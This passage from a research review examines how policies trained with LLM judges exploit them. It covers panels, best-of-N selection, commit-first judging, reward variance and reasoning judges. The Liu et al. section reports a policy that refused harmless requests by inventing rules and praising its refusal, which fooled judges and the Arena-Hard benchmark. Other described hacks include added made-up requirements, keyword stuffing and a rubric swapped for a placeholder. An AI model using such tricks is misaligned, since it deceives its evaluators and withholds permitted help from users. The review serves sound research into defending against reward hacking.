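| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B supplied the reward. The transfer to Llama was modest, and about half of Llama's loss in ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from rejecting more correct answers. Tidy solutions with wrong answers seem to transfer between judges more readily than strings such as "{", whose acceptance rates varied greatly across judges in Lyu and colleagues' audit.

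Requiring all three judges to agree barely helped. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama, the strictest judge, alone. Over three runs, the panel's average was 65%. The judges' individual leniency explains most of the panel's high acceptance rate, although Zhou attributes it to a blind spot that all such judges share. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Shared errors mattered more on the programming problems, where a panel of three judges accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors. But that panel still did better than its strictest member, which accepted 26%.

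Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% on the smaller set of test problems. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A different voting rule would not solve this problem, since any rule that accepts unanimously approved answers will accept an answer that fools every judge.

Studies of panels grading ordinary material also find that judges make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, n judges with average correlation r carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For the nine judges, this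 comes to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel of judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On a second set, the panel was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weighting method had access to the correct answers.

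A panel can still be more accurate than a single judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more independence than a new prompt. However, a different kind of model may add little independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes by a decision model on HealthBench. Three language-model judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

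### Exploitation without changing any weights

Even without training, a judge's mistakes affect which answer best-of-N selects. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. When the judge chose among all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the selected programs' true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

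The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate for its selected answers was 11 points below the true success rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a search in which answers could also build on earlier ones. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two best became the starting points for the next round. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged it using a prompt from a widely used evaluation framework. A second set of tests, hidden from the search, served as the gold check.

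One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 programs in the first and 93 in the second scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged ranges such as 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge quoted the faulty line, described what it did and praised it as correct. The error was already common in the first round, so the search mostly preserved a mistake that Sonnet 5 tended to make anyway.

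In *self-refinement*, a model revises a text in response to feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge scored and commented on each essay, the author rewrote it, and the cycle was repeated five times. Three human graders scored each version with the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

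Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge settle on the same misreading of the rubric. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays without the earlier exchanges, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays had not become better at fooling the model in general. The score inflation depended on the conversation, and it became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the wrong answers fooled judges that had never taken part in the training.

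A program that rewrites prompts can also exploit a judge, by putting the judge's preferences into a prompt instead of a policy's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract-review systems in which one model kept revising another's instructions to earn higher scores. A judge compared the reviewing model's explanations with those of human reviewers and heavily weighted certain keywords. The revising model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed introduction full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model became no more precise at finding problems. This evidence comes from a field report on small test sets, without a controlled comparison.

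In an earlier prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the scoring program assigned every item a default score of 3. These defaults were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones, so the system selected the broken prompt. Wahi now runs fixed checks on every proposed change and rejects any that fail, even if a model judge approves them.

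### Making the judge commit to its own answer

Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems on which it accepted wrong answers, so the difficulty was in how it used that ability. When it was told to solve each problem itself before grading but could still see the proposed answer, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers written after training.

The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own final answer before any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. This test had only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one mistake. On the full test set, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The false-positive rate was again about 1%, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

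The likely explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a value seen beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. A judge that reads a fluent solution may similarly follow its steps and reach the same result.

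If the judge solves the problem independently, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was 7% here, and it is usually well below that because two solvers who are both wrong often get different numbers. A false-positive rate of 71.9% shows that the judge either let the proposed answer influence its solution or never properly solved the problem.

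The extra room to reason may also have contributed. In the experiments with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the independent solver, Qwen3-4B, could write up to 2,048. On the same answers from two exploited runs, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones as an ordinary judge but at most 1% as an independent solver. This large difference can't be attributed to independent solving alone, because the token limit also changed.

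The remedy also prevented exploitation when Zhou used it as the reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed flat, so preventing exploitation was not enough to produce learning in this short training.

### Where committing first does not help

The method needs a judge that can solve the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, committing first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points when Qwen3-8B was the judge. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. Zhou's main experiment is unusually favorable because the judge could solve 93% of the problems while the answer format limited the policy to 20%. When a policy fails because a problem is too hard for the model, a judge built on the same model will often fail too.

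Gozel found both outcomes with the same judge. In the task of merging ranges, committing first cut the number of faulty programs with high scores from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. In a task that involved reading durations written as text, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and programs that did the same earned high scores. At the end of one run, the programs had an average score of 0.99 but did exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

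Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated judges, suggests having the judge solve a few tasks beforehand and checking its solutions. The judge failed the duration task in all three attempts, an accurate sign of the problem. But it also solved the range-merging task in only one of three attempts, so its success there depended partly on which solution it happened to choose.

Committing to one answer also makes little sense when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer was very useful for school mathematics but led a judge of summaries to flag correct sentences as errors. A judge would probably make the same mistake if it used its own essay or medical advice as the standard. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but has not tried this.

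Developers seldom use the method even where it fits. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 for tasks where a judge could commit to an answer first, but none required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem when it could already see the proposed answer, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

### Self-assigned rewards that improved performance

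When a task is much easier to check than to solve, a model can learn from its own verdicts without committing to an answer. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A puzzle may have many valid solutions, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model and saw only the final expression, not any explanation that might persuade it.

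Simonds and colleagues tried four judge prompts. The policy learned to exploit three of them, and the judge's scores increasingly overstated its real performance. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program supplied the reward. This shows that self-judging can work, but the researchers needed that program to tell which prompt the policy hadn't exploited. On a task without such a program, all four prompts might have looked equally successful.

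The same model also trained on integration problems that it had generated. It scored 43% on a qualifying exam for a university integration contest, an improvement of 8% over the original model. The exam has only 20 problems, so the model's one-point lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence that it is better at integration. When GPT-4o served as the judge for a different policy, that policy improved from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored 42%. An integral is easier to check than to find, so training with a judge may enable a policy to solve problems that the judge can't.

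In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to answer open-ended medical questions, using 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations. The model graded its own answers against the HealthBench rubrics. After training, it outscored GPT-5 on the hard conversations and was a better grader. Physicians wrote the rubrics, so the reward contained much outside knowledge even though the model did the grading. The test used the same kind of rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues showed that rubric scores can rise while the overall quality of medical answers falls.

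*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that some reported gains from rewarding a model's own confidence may arise because the test questions were already in the model's training data. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that the conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled.

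## Whether a larger or more accurate judge holds out longer

A model that grades its own answers is no more capable than the policy it grades, but a separate judge can be larger or more accurate. The results so far are mixed on whether this makes the judge harder to exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate judge made fewer mistakes throughout training. Huang and colleagues made a verifier more accurate, but their policy still exploited it.

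### Two accounts of what sets the pace

In the *gap account*, the speed of exploitation depends on how capable the judge is relative to the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two models. They give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and estimate the overseer's chance of success from the two ratings. In the *judge account*, the speed depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever the policy's ability.

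If the gap between the judge and the policy matters, a judge that works today will become exploitable as policies improve, and developers will have to keep upgrading it. A good judge should keep working without those upgrades if only its own quality matters.

Swapping in a weaker judge can't show whether the judge's quality or its lead over the policy matters, because the swap lowers both. Kenton and colleagues found that policies exploited a weaker judge faster, which both accounts predict. A proper test needs judges of different quality with similar leads over the policies they are paired with.

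### Wang's 12 pairings

Wang set up such a test on GSM8K, the school math problems on which Zhou's model judged itself. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and stayed fixed during training. Wang paired four of them with both policies and four with only one, and ran each of the 12 pairings two to four times.

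Wang measured each judge's discrimination before training as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. This measure is called the *AUC*. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Wang also fixed a cut-off for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. With f₀ as the judge's false-positive rate at that point and f as its later rate, Wang's rescaled rate, the *fooled fraction*, is

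h = (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀).

When Qwen2.5-3B judged the smaller policy, for example, its false-positive rate rose from 26.5% to about 86%, so h was 0.595/0.735, or 0.81. The *plateau* is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Wang gives onset at two thresholds, h = 0.5 and h = 0.3. The lower one is more useful here because the strongest judge's plateaus lie just below 0.5.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset step (h = 0.3) | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
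|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
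| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |

Accuracy barely rose in any pairing, and 10 of the 12 ended below their starting accuracy. The judge's acceptance rate for the same test answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. In the control runs, which used correct labels as the reward, the larger policy improved, but the smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The smaller policy's lack of progress may therefore have little to do with the judges.

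Even a gold check can mislead if it grades only the training answers. The accuracy of those answers rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. Training samples tokens at random, while Wang's test always took the most probable token. After 50 steps against Qwen2.5-3B, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 with the most probable token, which is within chance. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. The runs with correct labels showed the same pattern at step 50, so the early rise is no evidence that a judge is working.

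### What the accepted answers look like

The wrong answers that passed looked like ordinary solutions, unlike the empty strings that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judges. One, from the larger policy, was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest judge, scored it 0.82 out of 1.

Wang had a model sort 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error, which was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were about as common with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge (9 of 40) as with Qwen2.5-1.5B (10 of 40), so the stronger judge was not simply better at catching them. In the 11 pairings without Qwen3-0.6B, accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones, so the policies did not succeed by writing more.

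### Testing the gap against the judge

Wang defines the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The gap is larger between Qwen2.5-3B and the smaller policy (2.40) than between Qwen2.5-7B and the larger policy (1.49). Yet h reached 0.3 at step 17 with the 3B judge and at step 45 with the 7B judge, and the 3B judge's plateau was twice as high. If the gap determined how long a judge holds out, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long as the 7B judge. A second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B as the judges, gave the same result.

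The four judges that faced both policies can also be used to check the gap account. Each has a smaller lead over the larger policy, so if the account is right, the onset should come earlier with that policy. It came later with three of the four judges, although some of the differences are small.

Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap's correlation with the plateau was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither measure had a clear correlation with onset. These results therefore support the judge account more strongly for how far exploitation goes than for how soon it starts.

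Even so, 12 pairings are too few to distinguish the two accounts statistically. The interval for the difference between the two plateau correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The gap is the judge's AUC on the logit scale minus a constant that depends on the policy, so with only two policies the two measures are closely related. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

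The experiment also has no clear case of a policy overtaking its judge, which is where the gap account predicts the most trouble. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the test problems, almost as many as the policy. Its plateau of 0.98 was close to Qwen2.5-1.5B's 0.97, but a plateau of 0.97 leaves almost no room for a higher one.

### Size, family and a blind test

Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but size did not predict the plateau well across families. Against the same policy, the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo), and the OLMo judge did worse than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

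Judges that see a reference answer also vary a lot at the same size. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right verdict on 73% and Qwen3-8B on 94%. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 83%, compared with 92% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. A developer who picks a judge by parameter count could easily end up with a worse one.

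Wang also tried to predict the plateau before training. The *calibration slope*, which describes how steeply the odds that an answer is correct rise with the judge's raw score, was the best of eight candidate measures over the first eight pairings. Its rank correlation with the plateau had an absolute value of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang recorded the resulting predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges, Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo models.

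AUC ordered all three pairs of new judges correctly, while the calibration slope ordered only two. AUC also predicted the plateau more accurately, with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the slope. But a random measure would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive. Still, it shows that a measure can look nearly perfect on a few judges and fail on another family.

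### Why an accurate judge can still teach badly

AUC depends only on how a judge ranks answers. So does the usual accuracy score for reward models, which is the share of answer pairs the model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distance between the scores matters too. They measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. A judge that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly but gives the policy little to learn from.

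Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance before training, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate judge. The same judge may also work well for one policy and poorly for another, because the variance depends on which answers a policy tends to write.

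They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and used a strong reward model as the gold check. One judge was the gold model's own score, altered to bring the scores of likely answers closer together without changing any rankings. The policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate judge than with judges that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a learned judge also worked better than the unaltered gold score.

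After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, partly because the sample included the altered judge. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

These results concern short training, and accuracy matters more as training continues. With the learned judges, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in judge score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match. A wide spread of scores makes a model learn whatever the judge rewards faster, so it should also speed up exploitation. Closely spaced scores may be less of a handicap in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, unlike the method used in most of these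 experiments.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whose answers it ranks. One of the learned judges was trained only on answers from other models. It ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Razin and colleagues found that judges with this gap were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Published accuracy scores are measured on other models' answers, so they would have made this judge look like the best of the five.

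A judge's accuracy still roughly indicates whether training will improve the policy or make it worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in Yan and colleagues' training runs, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy may hardly matter. According to the same review, the xVerify verifier is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

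### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues reached their encouraging result, little loss with errors in up to 20% of rewards, by adding errors of a particular kind. For each group of answers, they flipped all the test results together with probability p, so that every pass became a failure and every failure a pass. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage A in the group. The average advantage is therefore

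(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 20%, the training signal keeps 60% of its strength on average and still points in the right direction. At p = 50%, it vanishes. This roughly matches the experiments, where performance dropped substantially at p = 40% and above.

Flipping results for individual answers does more damage than flipping them for a whole group, because it changes which answers in the group look best. The best score on held-out programming problems was 0.900 without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-answer flips. Even the tolerance for whole-group flips is uncertain, since the 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

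The program also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the policy could never learn which wrong answers would pass. Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

One experiment came closer to real blind spots by replacing the tests with a model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With Qwen3-4B, it peaked at 0.704 by step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. There was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different policy's answers, so the comparison can't show which difference between the judges mattered.

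In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) similarly found that random errors did less harm than real judges' errors, that accuracy before training poorly predicted success during training, and that more capable judges lost less accuracy.

### Why systematic errors are different

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models random errors mathematically, where J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. As long as J is positive, errors mainly slow learning.

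This analysis doesn't carry over to errors the policy can exploit, because training then changes J, and a judge whose errors look tolerable at the start can lose nearly all of its useful signal. Wang's figures allow a rough calculation if each score above the cut-off is treated as a full reward. When Qwen2.5-3B judged the smaller policy, J was 0.80 − 0.265, or about 0.54, before training. Once the false-positive rate reached 86%, J could be at most 0.14, even if the judge accepted every correct answer. For OLMo-2-1B, the limit fell to about 0.01. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was still 0.53, and the policy's accuracy held steady under that judge.

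Not every systematic error has this effect. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every correct answer it recognized as English but never rewarded a wrong answer. Their Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo policy learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words. Both then improved at arithmetic, although the wrong rejections had delayed their learning.

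To study wrongly accepted answers, the researchers repeated their keyword experiment with many three-token phrases, recording how often the policy used each phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they usually came with worse answers and to a plateau if they came with better ones. Rare phrases that came with worse answers disappeared and did no harm. Two equally accurate judges can therefore affect training very differently.

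Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect checker.

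## Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges gave a verdict as soon as they had read an answer, so they had to do all their checking before producing a word. A reasoning judge writes an analysis, often hundreds of words long, before giving its score. Reasoning judges usually do better on tests with prepared answers, which suggests that they might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using long training runs at Meta and Yale. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold judge, but when the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it had learned to fool the gold judge too.

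### Training two kinds of judge from one gold judge

The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large model replaces human graders. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their stronger training judge. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, mainly for how well they followed the instructions.

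Liu and colleagues used these scores to fine-tune smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges went through two stages. In the first, called *distillation*, they learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. In the second, they trained with GRPO on the reward

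1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is their own. A score that is off by three points earns 0.89, and an unreadable one earns −1. This stage mainly fixed the format of the output, reducing the share of unusable judgments from 5–10% to under 1%.

Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) were then trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 would give a reward of 7.4, so even a small shift in its probabilities affected training. A full run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, with another 32 running the reasoning judge.

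Some answers in early trials contained attempts to manipulate the judge, so the researchers added a rule to the judge's prompt that it should check for such attempts and treat any answer containing one as very poor.

### Judges that score at once

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores for the same policies fell. Even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent this, though with larger judges the gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later. Similarly, in Wang's math experiments, larger judges within a family resisted exploitation better.

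Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a penalty on KL divergence from the original policy, which they tested only with the 14B judge and the Llama policy. The policy exploited the judge at all four penalty strengths, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. For the second, they had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave the rubrics to the 14B judge, both when fine-tuning it and when using it to train policies. The rubrics slightly improved the 14B judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, but the policies still exploited it.

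### A sharp rise after 700 steps

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose together with the training judge's. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the usual reading of such curves, the training succeeded. Policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained with the 1.7B non-reasoning judge, but their gold scores later declined.

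The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every answer, the policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade it and praised its own refusal. When asked for an essay on habits to change in order to become successful, the policy replied that it was not allowed to write essays. The gold judge treated the rule as real in its reasoning, concluded that the refusal was correct and gave the answer a 9.

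Liu and colleagues changed the gold judge's prompt several times, even adding rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. A person reading a handful of the answers would have noticed immediately that they were useless.

The researchers think the sharp rise marks the point where the policies discovered an effective strategy. The training had no exploration bonus, so the policies found it through ordinary random sampling. The original Llama model would almost never have written the whole combination by chance. But the reward was finely graded, so each part could have earned slightly more reward before the others appeared. The strategy also fits almost any request, so nearly every training prompt could reinforce it. The researchers did not track when each part emerged, so this account is a guess.

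A shorter experiment would not have shown the rise. Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps and Wang for 150. Liu and colleagues used at least four times as many answers per step as Lyu and colleagues did.

### What mattered in the judge's training

Liu and colleagues trained several variants to find out why the reasoning judges produced such high gold scores. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers before it was used to train any policy. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

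| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.851 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.860 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 0.859 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 0.893 | kept rising |

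A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict how training against it would turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly better than any reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against it still ended up reward hacking. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than 0.01, yet only the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores.

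The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers had the gold judge reason at lower effort and distilled the shorter reasoning into new 8B judges. The original 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning, compared with 200 for the medium-effort version and 43 for the low-effort version. Policies trained with the low-effort judge showed the most severe reward hacking. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but their gold scores were lower on average than those of policies trained with the original judge.

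Reasoning helped little without fine-tuning. The original Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode soon gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, but their gold scores improved only slightly.

### Fooling a public benchmark

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues used Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark with 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. They applied the benchmark's correction for length and formatting.

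| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

On creative writing, the policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 11 points higher than GPT-4.1 and far higher than a Llama model almost nine times its size. It was much less successful on the hard prompts, and the policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

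The policy in the second row came from a separate run, in which an 8B reasoning judge compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so training took about six times as long, and the researchers tried only one policy. It learned to add made-up requirements to the user's request, requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. It also repeatedly praised its own answer. Without the correction for length and formatting, it scored over 97% on both sets of prompts.

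Under the benchmark's instructions for hard prompts, the judge must write its own answer before comparing the other two. Zhou found that committing to an answer first nearly eliminated false positives in school mathematics, but it did not stop GPT-4.1 from being misled here. In one judgment that Liu and colleagues published, GPT-4.1 read the policy's text before working out what the user wanted. It then wrote its own answer to fit the made-up requirements and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them. Hiding the answers until the judge has written its own, as Zhou did in the full test, should prevent this mistake.

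Chance variation can't explain scores this high. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 three times on the benchmark's hard prompts, with the same answers and instructions each time. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts between runs, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. A benchmark can thus be very repeatable and still give a model the wrong score.

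It is less clear whether the trick works on judges from other developers, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge. Yorke notes that the benchmark's official configuration uses Gemini 2.5, and Liu and colleagues did not report results with it.

### When the gold check shares the blind spot

The gold judge detected the exploits that worked on non-reasoning judges but missed the one that worked on reasoning judges. When the judge score and the gold score both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an exploit that works on both judges. The same problem applies to other studies that use a model as the gold check, including Aouad and colleagues' study, so their evidence of harm is usually stronger than their evidence of improvement.

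Distillation may have made the problem worse. It trained the small judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and they probably acquired some of its weaknesses. An answer that fools a distilled judge is then likely to fool the gold judge too. This would explain why the judges trained with GRPO alone led to exploits that the gold judge could detect, even though they agreed with it on ordinary answers almost as well as the distilled judges did.

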